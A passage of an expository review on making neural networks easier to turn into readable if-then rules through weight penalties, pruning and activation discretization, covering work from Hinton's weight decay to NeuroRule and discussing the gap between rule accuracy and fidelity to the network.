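# Training, pruning and discretizing neural networks so that rules can be extracted from them

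## What it takes to read rules out of a network

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read and check. Work on it began in the late 1980s. On some problems, neural networks classified new cases more accurately than programs that learn rules directly from data, but it was hard to tell why a network had put a case in a particular class. According to *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), a network stores what it has learned as numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, combined so that the effect of one input often depends on the values of the others. The reasons for a classification matter to a doctor who must rely on a network's diagnosis and to a scientist who hopes the network has found something new in the data.

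Some researchers extracted rules from the trained network as it was. Others first simplified the network so that there was less to interpret. They trained it with a penalty on large weights, pruned connections, and rounded the activations of its hidden units to discrete values. NeuroRule, a 1995 system for finding rules in databases, is the best-known example. It is unclear whether this simplification reveals what the original network had learned or replaces it with a simpler network.

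### A network with one hidden layer

The networks in this literature are mostly small, and Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, describe the usual design. Inputs enter at one end as numbers, often just 0 or 1 for the answer to a yes-or-no question. At the other end sits one output unit per class, and between the two lies a layer of hidden units. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies whatever passes along it. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a fixed number (its threshold, τ) and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. What comes out is the unit's activation, α:

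α = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − τ)

The curve tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Large positive sums come out close to 1, large negative sums close to −1, and only sums near zero land in between. Each output unit then forms a weighted sum of the hidden activations, with weights v of its own, and passes it through a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1:

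S = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁α₁ + v₂α₂ + … + vₕαₕ))

The network's answer is the class with the largest output. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples.

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, gives a typical if-then rule: if x₁ and not x₂ and x₅, then class 1. The rule uses only three of the inputs and contains no weights. Craven points out that such rules always exist for a network with discrete inputs and discrete classes, because the number of possible inputs is finite. Listing every input with the network's output would give an exact set of rules, but for any network of interest the list would be far too long to read.

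### Two obstacles

The first of two reasons Lu and colleagues gave for why short rules are hard to get is the number of input combinations. A unit with n binary inputs can receive up to 2ⁿ input patterns, and they thought that even n = 7, with 128 patterns, could make the rules lengthy. At n = 20 there are more than a million patterns. There are even more candidate rules. Craven counted 3ⁿ, because each input can appear in a rule as it is, appear negated, or be left out, which gives about 3.5 billion possible rules for 20 inputs.

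Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tried a method that went through a network unit by unit, looking for sets of incoming weights large enough to exceed the unit's threshold whatever the other inputs did. Because this search grows exponentially, they had to cap it. Even with the cap, the method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total on a network that recognizes promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Those rules classified new cases less accurately than the network did. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) gives the same exponential growth as the reason why methods that work through a network's internal connections typically scale only to very small networks.

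The second obstacle is that hidden units' activations can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and over a large set of cases they are practically continuous. A rule needs conditions that are either true or false, and "hidden unit 2 has an activation of 0.37" is one of an endless number of such conditions. To get around this, Towell and Shavlik assumed that every unit in a trained network is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and noted that most extraction methods of the time made the same assumption. Craven objected that hidden units often use the graded values in between.

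### A unit small enough to read

A single hidden unit with three binary inputs illustrates both obstacles and how to overcome them. Its weights are 4, 4 and 0.3, and its threshold is 6. The last column of the table gives the activation with the third connection removed.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Weighted sum − 6 | Activation | Activation without x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6.0 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
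| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5.7 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.964 | −0.964 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | −0.935 | −0.964 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.964 | −0.964 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 | −0.935 | −0.964 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.980 | 0.964 |

Dropping the third weight changes no activation by more than 0.03 and cuts the eight input patterns to four. The activations also fall into two widely separated groups, six close to −1 and two close to 1. Replacing each group with a single value, such as its average, leaves the unit with only two states. It is in the upper state exactly when both x₁ and x₂ equal 1, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". If this is the only hidden unit, and it feeds the output for class A through a large positive weight and the output for class B through a large negative one, the whole network can be written as "if x₁ and x₂, then class A; otherwise class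 B".

The numbers in this example make the rule easy to extract. If the weights stay the same but the threshold is lowered to 4.1, an input with only x₁ switched on gives an activation of −0.10, while x₁ together with x₃ gives 0.20. The small third weight now determines whether the activation is negative or positive. There is also a third group of activations in the middle of the range, which the rule "x₁ and x₂" does not cover. Whether a small weight matters therefore depends on where the sums fall on the activation curve and on how the output units use the result.

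Researchers who wanted rules therefore tried to make their networks more like the friendly case, by three operations:

- A penalty term adds to the training error a cost that grows with the size of the weights, so that training keeps a weight large only where it reduces the error enough to pay for itself.
- Pruning permanently removes connections or units that contribute little, usually with some retraining of the weights that remain.
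- Activation discretization replaces the continuous activations of a hidden unit by a few representative values or intervals.

These do not automatically help one another. Weight decay, the simplest penalty, pulls every weight towards zero, including the useful ones. If it shrank the two large weights in the example from 4 to 1 and the threshold from 6 to 1.5, the unit would still compute "x₁ and x₂", but its activations (with the third connection gone) would be −0.91, −0.46 and 0.46. The gap that discretization relies on would narrow by half. Much of the later work on penalties concerns how to shrink the small weights while leaving the large ones alone.

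### From the inside or from the outside

The worked example uses decompositional extraction, which builds rules unit by unit from a network's weights and activations, then combines them into rules that lead from inputs to classes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that such methods assume discrete activations after training. Penalties, pruning and discretization matter so much to these methods because they help make that assumption true.

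Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a closed box and builds rules only from its inputs and outputs. The standard example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN feeds cases to the network, records its outputs and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in a class) to reproduce them. Since the network can label any case, TREPAN can generate as many new ones as it needs. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. TREPAN doesn't require a particular network design or training method, so the network doesn't have to be pruned. However, the tree describes only the network's outputs, not what any hidden unit does. The two terms are still in use, for instance in *Bern2Edge* (2026), which presents a method for running compact rule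 sets on small devices.

Papers of both kinds usually compare their rules with those of C4.5, a program that learns a decision tree from the data without using a network. It repeatedly splits the training examples using whichever test on a single attribute gives the most information about their class, then cuts back branches that do not appear to improve accuracy on new cases.

### Accuracy and fidelity

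Two measures of quality recur in this literature. For a set X of test cases, write h(x) for the correct answer to case x, R(x) for the answer of the rule set and N(x) for the answer of a network. In a form equivalent to the definitions that Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sets out:

accuracy of R = (number of cases in X with R(x) = h(x)) / (number of cases in X)

fidelity of R to N = (number of cases in X with R(x) = N(x)) / (number of cases in X)

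Accuracy compares the rules with the truth, fidelity with a network, right or wrong. Craven and Shavlik reported both for TREPAN on four problems, with C4.5 as the baseline:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
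| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On promoters the extracted tree gave the correct answer more often than it gave the network's answer. On heart disease it was less accurate, yet matched its network far better. Accuracy figures alone leave fidelity wide open, and simple counting shows how wide. If a network has accuracy a and a rule set has accuracy b on the same cases, they must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of them, and exactly one of them must be right on at least the difference between a and b. Hence

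a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|

For the promoter problem, fidelity could be anywhere from 78.2% to 97.0%. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as a fifth of all cases. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts rules from deep networks, still treats the accuracy of its rules as a demonstration of high fidelity. It reports 96.3% accuracy for its best network and 94% for the rules, against 84.4% for a decision tree. If the network and the rules were tested on the same cases, fidelity could be as low as 90.3%.

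Even when fidelity is measured, a single figure can mislead. Towell and Shavlik tested rules on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts surplus stretches out of a gene's message. Rules from their preferred method matched the network on 93% of the training examples, but the match was 95% where the network was right and only 31% where it was wrong. The rules therefore captured the task but much less of how the network failed at it. That may suit someone who wants a good classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network will go wrong. By 2004 this conflict between fidelity and accuracy had become a separate subject of dispute.

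### Faithful to which network?

The definition of fidelity contains an N, and when researchers reshape a network before they extract rules, several networks could stand in that place. The full sequence runs as follows:

1. the ordinary network, trained for its task alone;
2. the dense network, fully connected but trained with a penalty;
3. the pruned network, left after the removal of connections and retraining;
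4. the discretized network, with a few fixed values in place of the hidden activations;
5. the rule set.

The pruned and discretized networks are each made by editing the network before them. The dense network instead comes from its own training run, which minimizes a different quantity from the one used to train an ordinary network. Most studies don't train the ordinary network at all.

A claim that rules are faithful must therefore specify which network they are faithful to. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) formally defines a rule as a statement that if the input to a given network N meets one condition, the output of N meets another. Such a statement holds for every input or fails for some, and it can't be tested without N. Writers in the 1990s were often less exact. Setiono and Liu (1995) state in the abstract of *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*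 that the rules "preserve high predictive accuracy of original networks", where "original" could mean the network before or after pruning. The two can differ in accuracy. Lu and colleagues report that their rules kept the accuracy of the pruned network, but that the dense network had been more accurate. Both papers' claims are also about accuracy, which by the inequality above establishes little about fidelity to the network at any stage.

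Small losses can add up across the stages. If each stage agrees with the one before it on 95% of cases, the rule set may disagree with the ordinary network on as many as 20%. By contrast, *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks designed so that, under certain conditions on their units, a logical formula represents the network exactly. Fidelity to that network is then perfect by construction, but it does not show what an ordinary network would have learned from the same data.

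The central question is how well rules that match the discretized or pruned network also describe the dense network, and the ordinary network that training would have produced without the aim of extracting rules. If the agreement holds all the way back to the ordinary network, shaping may have revealed something that was already there. If it fails at some stage, that is where a simpler network replaced the earlier one. Because decompositional rules also describe hidden units, matching answers are only part of the test. Two networks can agree on every case and still compute their answers differently.

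## Penalties, pruning and discrete units before NeuroRule, 1986 to 1994

Researchers had been reshaping networks for almost ten years by the time NeuroRule appeared. Many wanted better predictions or faster hardware, and easier-to-read networks were at most a by-product. But a smaller group changed training so that people could understand the resulting network, and one of the earliest penalties on weights had that purpose.

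### Weight decay in a network of family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees with identical structure, one English and one Italian, each containing 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to output the matching person or people. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees. Each person was represented by a single active input out of 24, so the input contained no information about what people had in common. These 24 inputs fed six hidden units, and Hinton wanted to know what those units had learned to represent.

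He introduced weight decay "to make it easier to interpret the weights". After each update, he cut every weight by 0.2%:

w ← 0.998 × (w + Δw)

Here Δw is the change that reduces the error. If Δw stays at zero, a weight keeps 0.998ᵗ of its size after t updates, halving every ln 0.5 / ln 0.998 ≈ 346 updates. Hinton ran 1,500 updates, which leaves 5%. Since all weights began between −0.3 and 0.3, an unused one would end up no larger than 0.015 in magnitude. A useful weight stops shrinking once Δw offsets the decay, so Hinton could take its final size as a sign of how much it helped to reduce the error. The procedure has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

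Without decay, the network needed only 573 updates to reach negligible error. After that many updates with decay, an unused weight would still be about a third of its starting size, so the long training run helped make the weights readable.

Hinton could then read several of the six units from their weights. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to, and a third encoded the generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Nobody had given the network these categories. The generation unit is an early example of a hidden unit with three meaningful levels, and a reader who expected only "on" and "off" would have misread it.

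The penalty had a side effect, which Hinton pointed out himself. Two units that each do half of a job cost less than one unit that does all of it:

(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w² < w²

Weight decay sometimes produced two units with very similar weights, each half the size that a single unit would have needed. Someone counting the network's features would then count the same one twice because of the penalty, not because of anything in the family trees. Hinton must have trained a network without decay, since he gives its training time, but he shows only the weights of the network with decay. It is therefore unclear whether nationality, branch and generation would have been as easy to find in the network without decay.

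### Skeletonization

Hinton's reading depended on large weights being important. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1989), gave a simple example in which a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Their network had four inputs, A to D. A alone determined the correct output, while B and C merely correlated with it, at 0.6 and 0.2. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weights from A, B and C were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. Judging by size, B would seem to have a substantial share in the decision. Yet removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing C raised it by only 0.06. A large weight can be unimportant because other weights cancel its effect, because the unit it feeds is already close to its limit, or because the unit it comes from hardly varies, so that a fixed threshold could have the same effect.

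Mozer and Smolensky therefore defined the relevance of a unit by what happens when it is gone:

ρᵢ = error without unit i − error with unit i

Measuring this directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit. To estimate it more cheaply, they imagined a gate g on the output of each unit, open at 1 and closed at 0:

activation of unit j = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ gᵢ αᵢ)

Here f is the S-shaped curve. The relevance of unit i is the error at gᵢ = 0 minus the error at gᵢ = 1. If the error changed along a straight line between those two points, its slope at the open end would be enough to calculate the difference:

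ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂gᵢ, taken at gᵢ = 1

A single backward pass, much like the one used in training, gives this slope for all units at once without changing the gates. Because the slope fluctuated a lot during training, they took a running average that gave the newest value a weight of 20%. The estimated relevance of input A was 0.46, far below the true value of 5.36. But the estimate still ranked A far above the other inputs, and the method uses only the ranking.

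The experimenter trains the network until every output is within a set margin of its target, estimates the relevance of each unit, removes the least relevant one, and repeats these steps. The number of units to remove is decided in advance.

To compute relevance, Mozer and Smolensky measured error as the absolute difference between output and target, although they trained the weights on the squared difference. The choice mattered in their rule-plus-exception problem, where the output should be on if A and B are both on (the rule) or if all four inputs are off (the exception). Networks with two hidden units used one for the rule and one for the exception. The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs and the exception unit for one. With absolute error, the average relevance over 100 runs was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the averages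 were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit wrongly ranked higher.

The slope of a squared error is twice the remaining error, so cases that the network has learned well have little effect on training. The network always learns the exception last. If an error of 0.01 remains on each of the fifteen ordinary cases and 0.2 on the exception, the fifteen slopes add up to 0.30, while the exception's slope is 0.40.

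If the exception unit were pruned next, the remaining network would compute "A and B" and be wrong on one input in 16. Mozer and Smolensky accepted such errors, arguing that someone who wants to understand a network through rules may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. But the pruned network's fidelity to the dense network would be only 93.75%, and the input on which they differ is the exception that half of the dense network's hidden units had learned.

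They also used the method to search for short rules. In one problem, seven features described a set of trains, and either of two pairs was enough to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. The dense network used nearly all seven features, because six correlated with the direction. In each of 100 runs, skeletonization cut the inputs to one of the two sufficient pairs. A random choice would succeed 9.5% of the time, since only two of the 21 possible pairs work.

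That is an impressive result for a method of finding rules, but it is weak evidence that the rules describe the dense network, because the dense network gave weight to almost every feature and the pruned one used only two. The two successful pairs also lead to different rules, one about long cars and triangular loads and the other about open cars and white wheels. These rules agree on the trains in the problem but might disagree on a new train.

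The multiplexer test did include an ordinary network. The network receives four data inputs and two selector inputs, and must output the data input that the selectors indicate. Of 100 networks that began with four hidden units, 17 failed to learn this within 1,000 passes through the examples. When Mozer and Smolensky started with eight units and trimmed them to four, none failed, and the typical run was slightly shorter, at 45 passes instead of 52. On random pairs of inputs and outputs, trimming from six units to two reduced the failure rate from 17% to 8.3%. These comparisons measure how reliably and quickly the networks learned. They don't show whether the four remaining units computed the same thing as the original eight.

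Removing a hidden unit often left the network within its performance target even without retraining. In those cases the remaining units already had the simpler solution, so retraining can't have created it. The evidence from skeletonization is therefore mixed, because some of the hidden units were spare, but the minimal set of inputs in the train problem emerged only as the network changed.

### Smaller networks for better predictions

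Most penalties and pruning methods of these years aimed instead to improve accuracy on new cases, since a network with too many weights fits the accidents of its training data. Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation* (1989), penalized the total weight attached to each hidden unit so that training could eliminate whole units. Compared with ordinary networks trained on recordings of spoken digits, networks trained with the penalty needed fewer hidden units, about 12 on average instead of 17, and their accuracy on new recordings tended to be higher. But the penalty also made training harder. In tests where the network had to tell whether the number of active inputs was odd or even, as many as 75% of runs failed to converge.

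Hanson and Pratt also looked inside an ordinary network, which few others did. Its task was to separate two interlocking groups of points, which can be done with three straight lines. A typical network with 16 hidden units drew nine lines through the area and used seven of them. A three-line rule could therefore separate the points without accurately describing how the network separated them.

Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (1991), used a penalty that levels off for large weights. This removes the side effect that Hinton had noticed, at least for strong connections: when the total weight that a unit needs is well above a chosen scale, one large weight incurs a smaller penalty than two weights half its size. They wanted to forecast sunspots and exchange rates. On exchange rates, a network trained with no precaution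 against overfitting failed on new data, while theirs explained between 2.5% and 4% of the variation. There was little point in asking whether the small network was faithful to the ordinary one, because the ordinary one had learned nothing that applied to new data.

They remark near the end that the penalty makes the solution easier to interpret, because the sizes of the remaining weights showed which inputs mattered. Only one or two of the five hidden units survived. Their activations stayed between −0.4 and 0.4, where the activation function is almost linear, and a purely linear network forecast about as well. Such a network is easy to read as a weighted sum, but it is a bad starting point for if-then rules because its activations have no separate groups to round to.

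In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to make networks smaller, faster and more accurate, not to extract rules. They used the curvature of the error to estimate how much deleting each weight would increase the error, and ranked the weights by that estimate. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, they deleted about 60% of the 2,578 adjustable parameters. After retraining, the error was almost unchanged on both the training examples and new ones. Deleting the smallest weights first increased the error noticeably more.

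Rule extraction does appear among the aims of Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993). Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also takes into account how weights interact, and adjusts all remaining weights whenever it removes one. They tested it on the MONK's problems, three artificial tasks that researchers used to compare learning programs:

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
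|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% | 97.2% |

On the first two problems, the pruned and earlier networks were always right, so the pruned network had perfect fidelity to the earlier one. On the third, the two could have agreed on between 94.4% and 100% of cases. The earlier networks were trained with weight decay, so this comparison also lacks an ordinary network. Hassibi and Stork stated that the logical rules behind the data could be recovered from networks this small, for instance by Towell and Shavlik's methods, but they did not extract any.

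Their analysis also gives a reason for caution when interpreting a pruned network, because two reasonable methods can keep different weights from the same trained network. In their example, two weights can partly substitute for each other. Pruning by size removes the smaller weight, and retraining then enlarges the other. Optimal Brain Surgeon instead removes the larger weight and enlarges the smaller. Neither result shows that the trained network had been using both weights.

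### Writing rules back into the network

Some researchers wanted the network to take on a symbolic form while it was still learning. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991), in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, described RuleNet, a network that learned to manipulate strings of symbols. It learned rules of the form "if this condition holds, perform that action", as well as which symbols belonged to the same category. At various points during training, they extracted rules from the weights, put them back into the network and resumed training, a procedure they called iterative projection. *The Connectionist Scientist Game* likens this to scientific work, in which the rules are hypotheses and further training tests them. The procedure also fits Shavlik's framework for combining symbolic and neural learning, in which symbolic knowledge is inserted into a network,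 refined by training and extracted again, though RuleNet repeated this cycle many times.

The projection uses weight templates, which Alexander and Mozer later generalized in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994). A template is a pattern of weights that computes a known logical expression. For inputs of 0 and 1, a unit with weights p, p and 0 and a threshold of 1.5p computes "x₁ and x₂" if p is large. To extract a rule from a unit, one finds the best value of p for each template and picks the template closest to the unit's actual weights.

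The unit from the earlier example, with weights 4, 4 and 0.3 and a threshold of 6, almost perfectly matches the template for "x₁ and x₂". The best p is 4, and the only discrepancy is the weight of 0.3. Alexander and Mozer measured mismatch as the squared distance from the template divided by the squared length of the weight vector, which here is 0.13%. If the threshold is 4.1 instead, the closest template is still "x₁ and x₂", now with p = 3.33 and a mismatch of 3.7%. Even with this small mismatch, the original unit has an activation of 0.20 when x₁ and x₃ are on, while the template gives −0.93. The rule isn't quite true of the original network, but it becomes true if the template's weights replace the original ones.

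McMillan and colleagues report that RuleNet learned and generalized better than other neural networks on the task. Those networks had no rules written into them, and their accuracy on new strings differed from RuleNet's, so RuleNet's rules cannot fully describe what they did.

Alexander and Mozer extracted their rules only after training. The main obstacle was the number of possible expressions of the form "at least n of these m conditions". A unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion of them. They showed that, for inputs of −1 and 1, looking at the weights first reduces the candidates to 110. On a few problems they also used weight decay or a penalty on hidden activations that were not close to either extreme. On a breast cancer problem, they allowed only positive weights into the hidden units.

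They mention no such intervention for two other problems, so these fairly test the approach on more or less ordinary networks. On congressional voting, the rules were as accurate on new cases as the network (95.9% against 95.7%). On promoters, a single rule replaced the network and accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 87.6%, so fidelity can have been at most 93.4%. Alexander and Mozer thought the loss of accuracy worthwhile, since Towell and Shavlik's more accurate rules for the same task were long weighted sums that people may find hard to reason about.

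### Three permitted weights

A template does not fix the size of p, and if p is small the unit will still produce graded activations. Blassig's GDS (1994) fixed the size of the weights. According to Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* (1997), GDS restricts every weight to −6, 0 or 6 and adds a penalty meant to bring many weights to zero. Each unit's bias, a fixed number added to its weighted inputs (the negative of a threshold), must be −3 or 3.

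These numbers work because they keep a unit's total input at least 3 away from zero, provided that all inputs are 0 or 1 and the activation curve runs from 0 to 1. Let k be the number of active inputs with a weight of 6 minus the number with a weight of −6. The total input is then 6k − 3 or 6k + 3, which is always an odd multiple of 3 because k is a whole number.

| k | Total with bias −3 | Activation | Total with bias 3 | Activation |
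|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −9 | 0.0001 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9999 | 15 | 1.0000 |

So every activation is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and no separate discretization step is needed. The logic is also easy to read. With a bias of −3, a unit is on when more positive than negative inputs are active. If all its weights are positive, it computes "x₁ or x₂ or …". With a bias of 3, a unit is on unless the active negative inputs outnumber the active positive ones. If all its weights are negative, it computes "none of these".

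The network cannot represent "x₁ and x₂" directly, because that would take a bias of about −9. It has to build it from negations, for example as "neither not-x₁ nor not-x₂". This takes one unit if the data include inputs for the opposites, and otherwise requires another layer. In later layers, the small outputs of units that are "off" can also cause errors. A hidden unit that is "off" at 0.047 still adds 0.28 to the next unit through a weight of 6. Eleven of them add 3.1, enough to outweigh a bias of −3 and switch that unit on when it should be off. The penalty that sets weights to zero therefore helps keep the logic correct as well as short.

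The restriction must apply during training, because rounding an ordinary network's weights afterwards can change what it computes. For example, the earlier unit with weights 4, 4 and 0.3 and a bias of −6 computes "x₁ and x₂". Rounding these to the nearest permitted values gives 6, 6, 0 and −3, and the unit then computes "x₁ or x₂". Rules from GDS are therefore exact, or nearly so, for a network trained under the restriction, but they can't explain a network already trained without it. In 1995, Sebastian Thrun raised this limitation against special training methods in general.

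### Weights that settle into groups

Soft weight-sharing is a gentler way to make weights take on a few values. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* mentions the strict version, in which the designer divides the connections into subsets and forces all weights in a subset to be identical. That can be very effective if the task has obvious symmetries. When it has none, nobody knows in advance which weights belong together. The soft version, which Nowlan and Hinton introduced in 1992, lets training find out. It adds this penalty to the error:

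−Σᵢ log( Σₖ πₖ N(wᵢ; μₖ, σₖ²) )

N is the normal distribution's bell curve. Group k has centre μₖ, width σₖ and a share πₖ of the weights. The penalty is small for a weight near the centre of a group and larger for one between groups, so it pulls each weight mainly towards the groups that already fit it best. Training adjusts the centres, widths and shares along with the weights. Weight decay is similar to using a single group with its centre fixed at zero.

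Equal weights make rules easier to extract because a unit's activation then depends only on how many of its inputs are on, not which ones. If a unit has 20 inputs with different weights, its activation can differ for each of more than a million input patterns. With equal weights, there are at most 21 possible activations. A single rule such as "at least 5 of these 20 inputs are on" can then replace thousands of rules that list specific inputs.

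Towell and Shavlik's preferred method used the same idea. It grouped similar weights, replaced each with its group's average, and dropped groups that made no difference. They had applied it to networks set up from existing rules about the subject, so the weights started out in groups. To use the method where no such rules existed, Craven and Shavlik's *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* (1993) trained networks with soft weight-sharing so that the weights would form groups. It found that the extracted rules were more accurate on new cases than those of C4.5.

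C4.5 is a good benchmark for whether the rules are useful, but it can't show whether the penalty only tidied weights that would have differed in an ordinary network or led training to another solution. In a unit with a threshold of 6, changing weights of 3.7, 4.1 and 4.2 to 4 each makes no difference to the rule "at least two of three". If the weights are 2, 4 and 5 instead, the first two together only just reach the threshold, and replacing each weight with the average of 3.67 raises their sum clearly above it, so grouping would have altered what the unit does.

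### States that drift

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its hidden activations back in with the next symbol, so the activations serve as a memory. For such a network, the natural counterpart of a rule set is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to a fixed table. For example, a machine that accepts any string of a's and b's with at least one b needs only two states, "no b yet" and "b seen".

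Researchers extracted finite-state machines from trained networks by recording hidden activations on many strings, grouping them into clusters and treating each cluster as a state. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, found that clusters formed during training but gradually became unstable as the test strings grew longer.

A made-up unit shows how that can happen. Suppose a positive activation stands for "b seen", and the network has just read a b, which sets the unit to 0.90. From then on it reads only a's, and each one changes the activation from α to tanh(2α − 0.55).

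| Number of a's since the b | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.25 |
| 25 | −0.05 |
| 30 | −0.99 |

On strings with up to ten a's after the b, the "b seen" activations lie between 0.71 and 0.90 and the "no b yet" activations lie near −0.99, so a clustering program would correctly find a machine with two states. But after 25 a's, the unit's activation no longer indicates that a b has appeared. Training on short strings doesn't correct this, because the network already classifies them all correctly. A small change would prevent the failure. With 0.50 in place of 0.55, the activation would settle at 0.80 and stay there.

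On long strings, then, the extracted machine is more accurate than the network but not faithful to it.

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth made the states discrete during training. After each step they passed every state activation through a hard threshold, so that only two values could go on to the next step. For the unit in the table, this would reset 0.85, its value after the first a, to 0.90, and do the same after each further a, so the drift could never build up. Hard thresholds make training difficult because weights are adjusted according to how the error changes when a weight changes slightly, and a hard threshold is flat almost everywhere. They therefore used the threshold to compute the network's answer and the slope of the smooth curve to adjust the weights. They describe the slope as a heuristic hint, because it isn't the true slope of the function that the network computes.

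In a comparison, the discrete network learned finite-state machines about as well as the continuous one, without the instability. Its states were isolated points, so the machine could be extracted without clustering and described the network on strings of every length. The two kinds of network behaved alike on short strings but differently on long ones.

*A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (Das and Mozer, 1994) presented DOLCE, a system whose discrete states develop during training instead of having their values fixed beforehand. DOLCE assumes that the task requires a finite number of states and that the network is always in one of them, but that inaccurate weights add noise to its activations. At each step, it infers the most probable state from the noisy activations. It generalized significantly better than earlier neural networks on such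 tasks.

The assumption about noise is sensible if the goal is to find the right machine, but harder to justify if the goal is to explain an ordinary network. In the example above, the network rejects a string that it should accept because of the slow slide from 0.90 to −0.05. Treating the slide as noise corrects the answer but removes the only explanation of the mistake.

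## How NeuroRule trained and pruned a network, 1995

NeuroRule combined a penalty, pruning and activation discretization in one procedure for extracting rules. Lu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, presented it at a database conference in Zurich. Most database researchers thought neural networks were poorly suited to data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases. They complained that training took too many passes through the data, that it was hard to build existing knowledge into a network, and that the rules a network learned were hidden in its connections and weights.

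Lu and colleagues thought the most urgent problem was that a neural network's rules are buried inside it. A database user can check an explicit rule and turn it into a query that retrieves every record it covers. Such a rule usually mentions only a few attributes, so the database can also use an index to find those records quickly. They thought it was impossible to extract such concise rules from a dense network, so their method depended heavily on how much of the network they could remove first.

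### What training minimized

Training began with random weights between −1 and 1 and minimized the sum of an error E and a penalty P. The error was the cross-entropy:

E = −Σᵢ Σₚ [ tᵢₚ log Sᵢₚ + (1 − tᵢₚ) log(1 − Sᵢₚ) ]

Here Sᵢₚ is the network's output p for training case i. The target tᵢₚ is 1 if the case belongs to class p and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues chose cross-entropy over the more common squared error because training converges faster. If an output is 0.02 when it should be 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the output unit's weighted sum has magnitude 0.98. The slope of the squared error has magnitude only 0.04, because the output curve is almost flat there, so training barely corrects the mistake.

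The choice of error function matters even more when a penalty counteracts the correction. Goh and Abidi (1999), in *Re-visiting Backpropagation Network Optimization*, tested the same approach on two small data sets. On the larger one, with 625 cases, they could not train any network that combined squared error with a penalty, even with around a million training cycles. Networks with a logarithmic error like NeuroRule's learned the task, but only when the penalty was weak.

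NeuroRule's penalty has two parts:

P = ε₁ Σ βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ Σ w²

Both sums run over all the weights in the network, including the outgoing weights v. The constant ε₁ sets the strength of the saturating part, which levels off for large weights, as Weigend and colleagues' penalty does, and β determines how soon. The constant ε₂ sets the strength of the quadratic part, which is ordinary weight decay.

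What matters during training is the slope of each part, since that is how hard it pushes a weight towards zero. The slope of the saturating part is 2βw / (1 + βw²)², and that of the quadratic part is 2w. For β = 10, before multiplication by ε₁ and ε₂, they come to:

| Weight | Cost, saturating part | Push, saturating part | Push, quadratic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 1.653 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.165 | 2 |
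| 3 | 0.989 | 0.007 | 6 |

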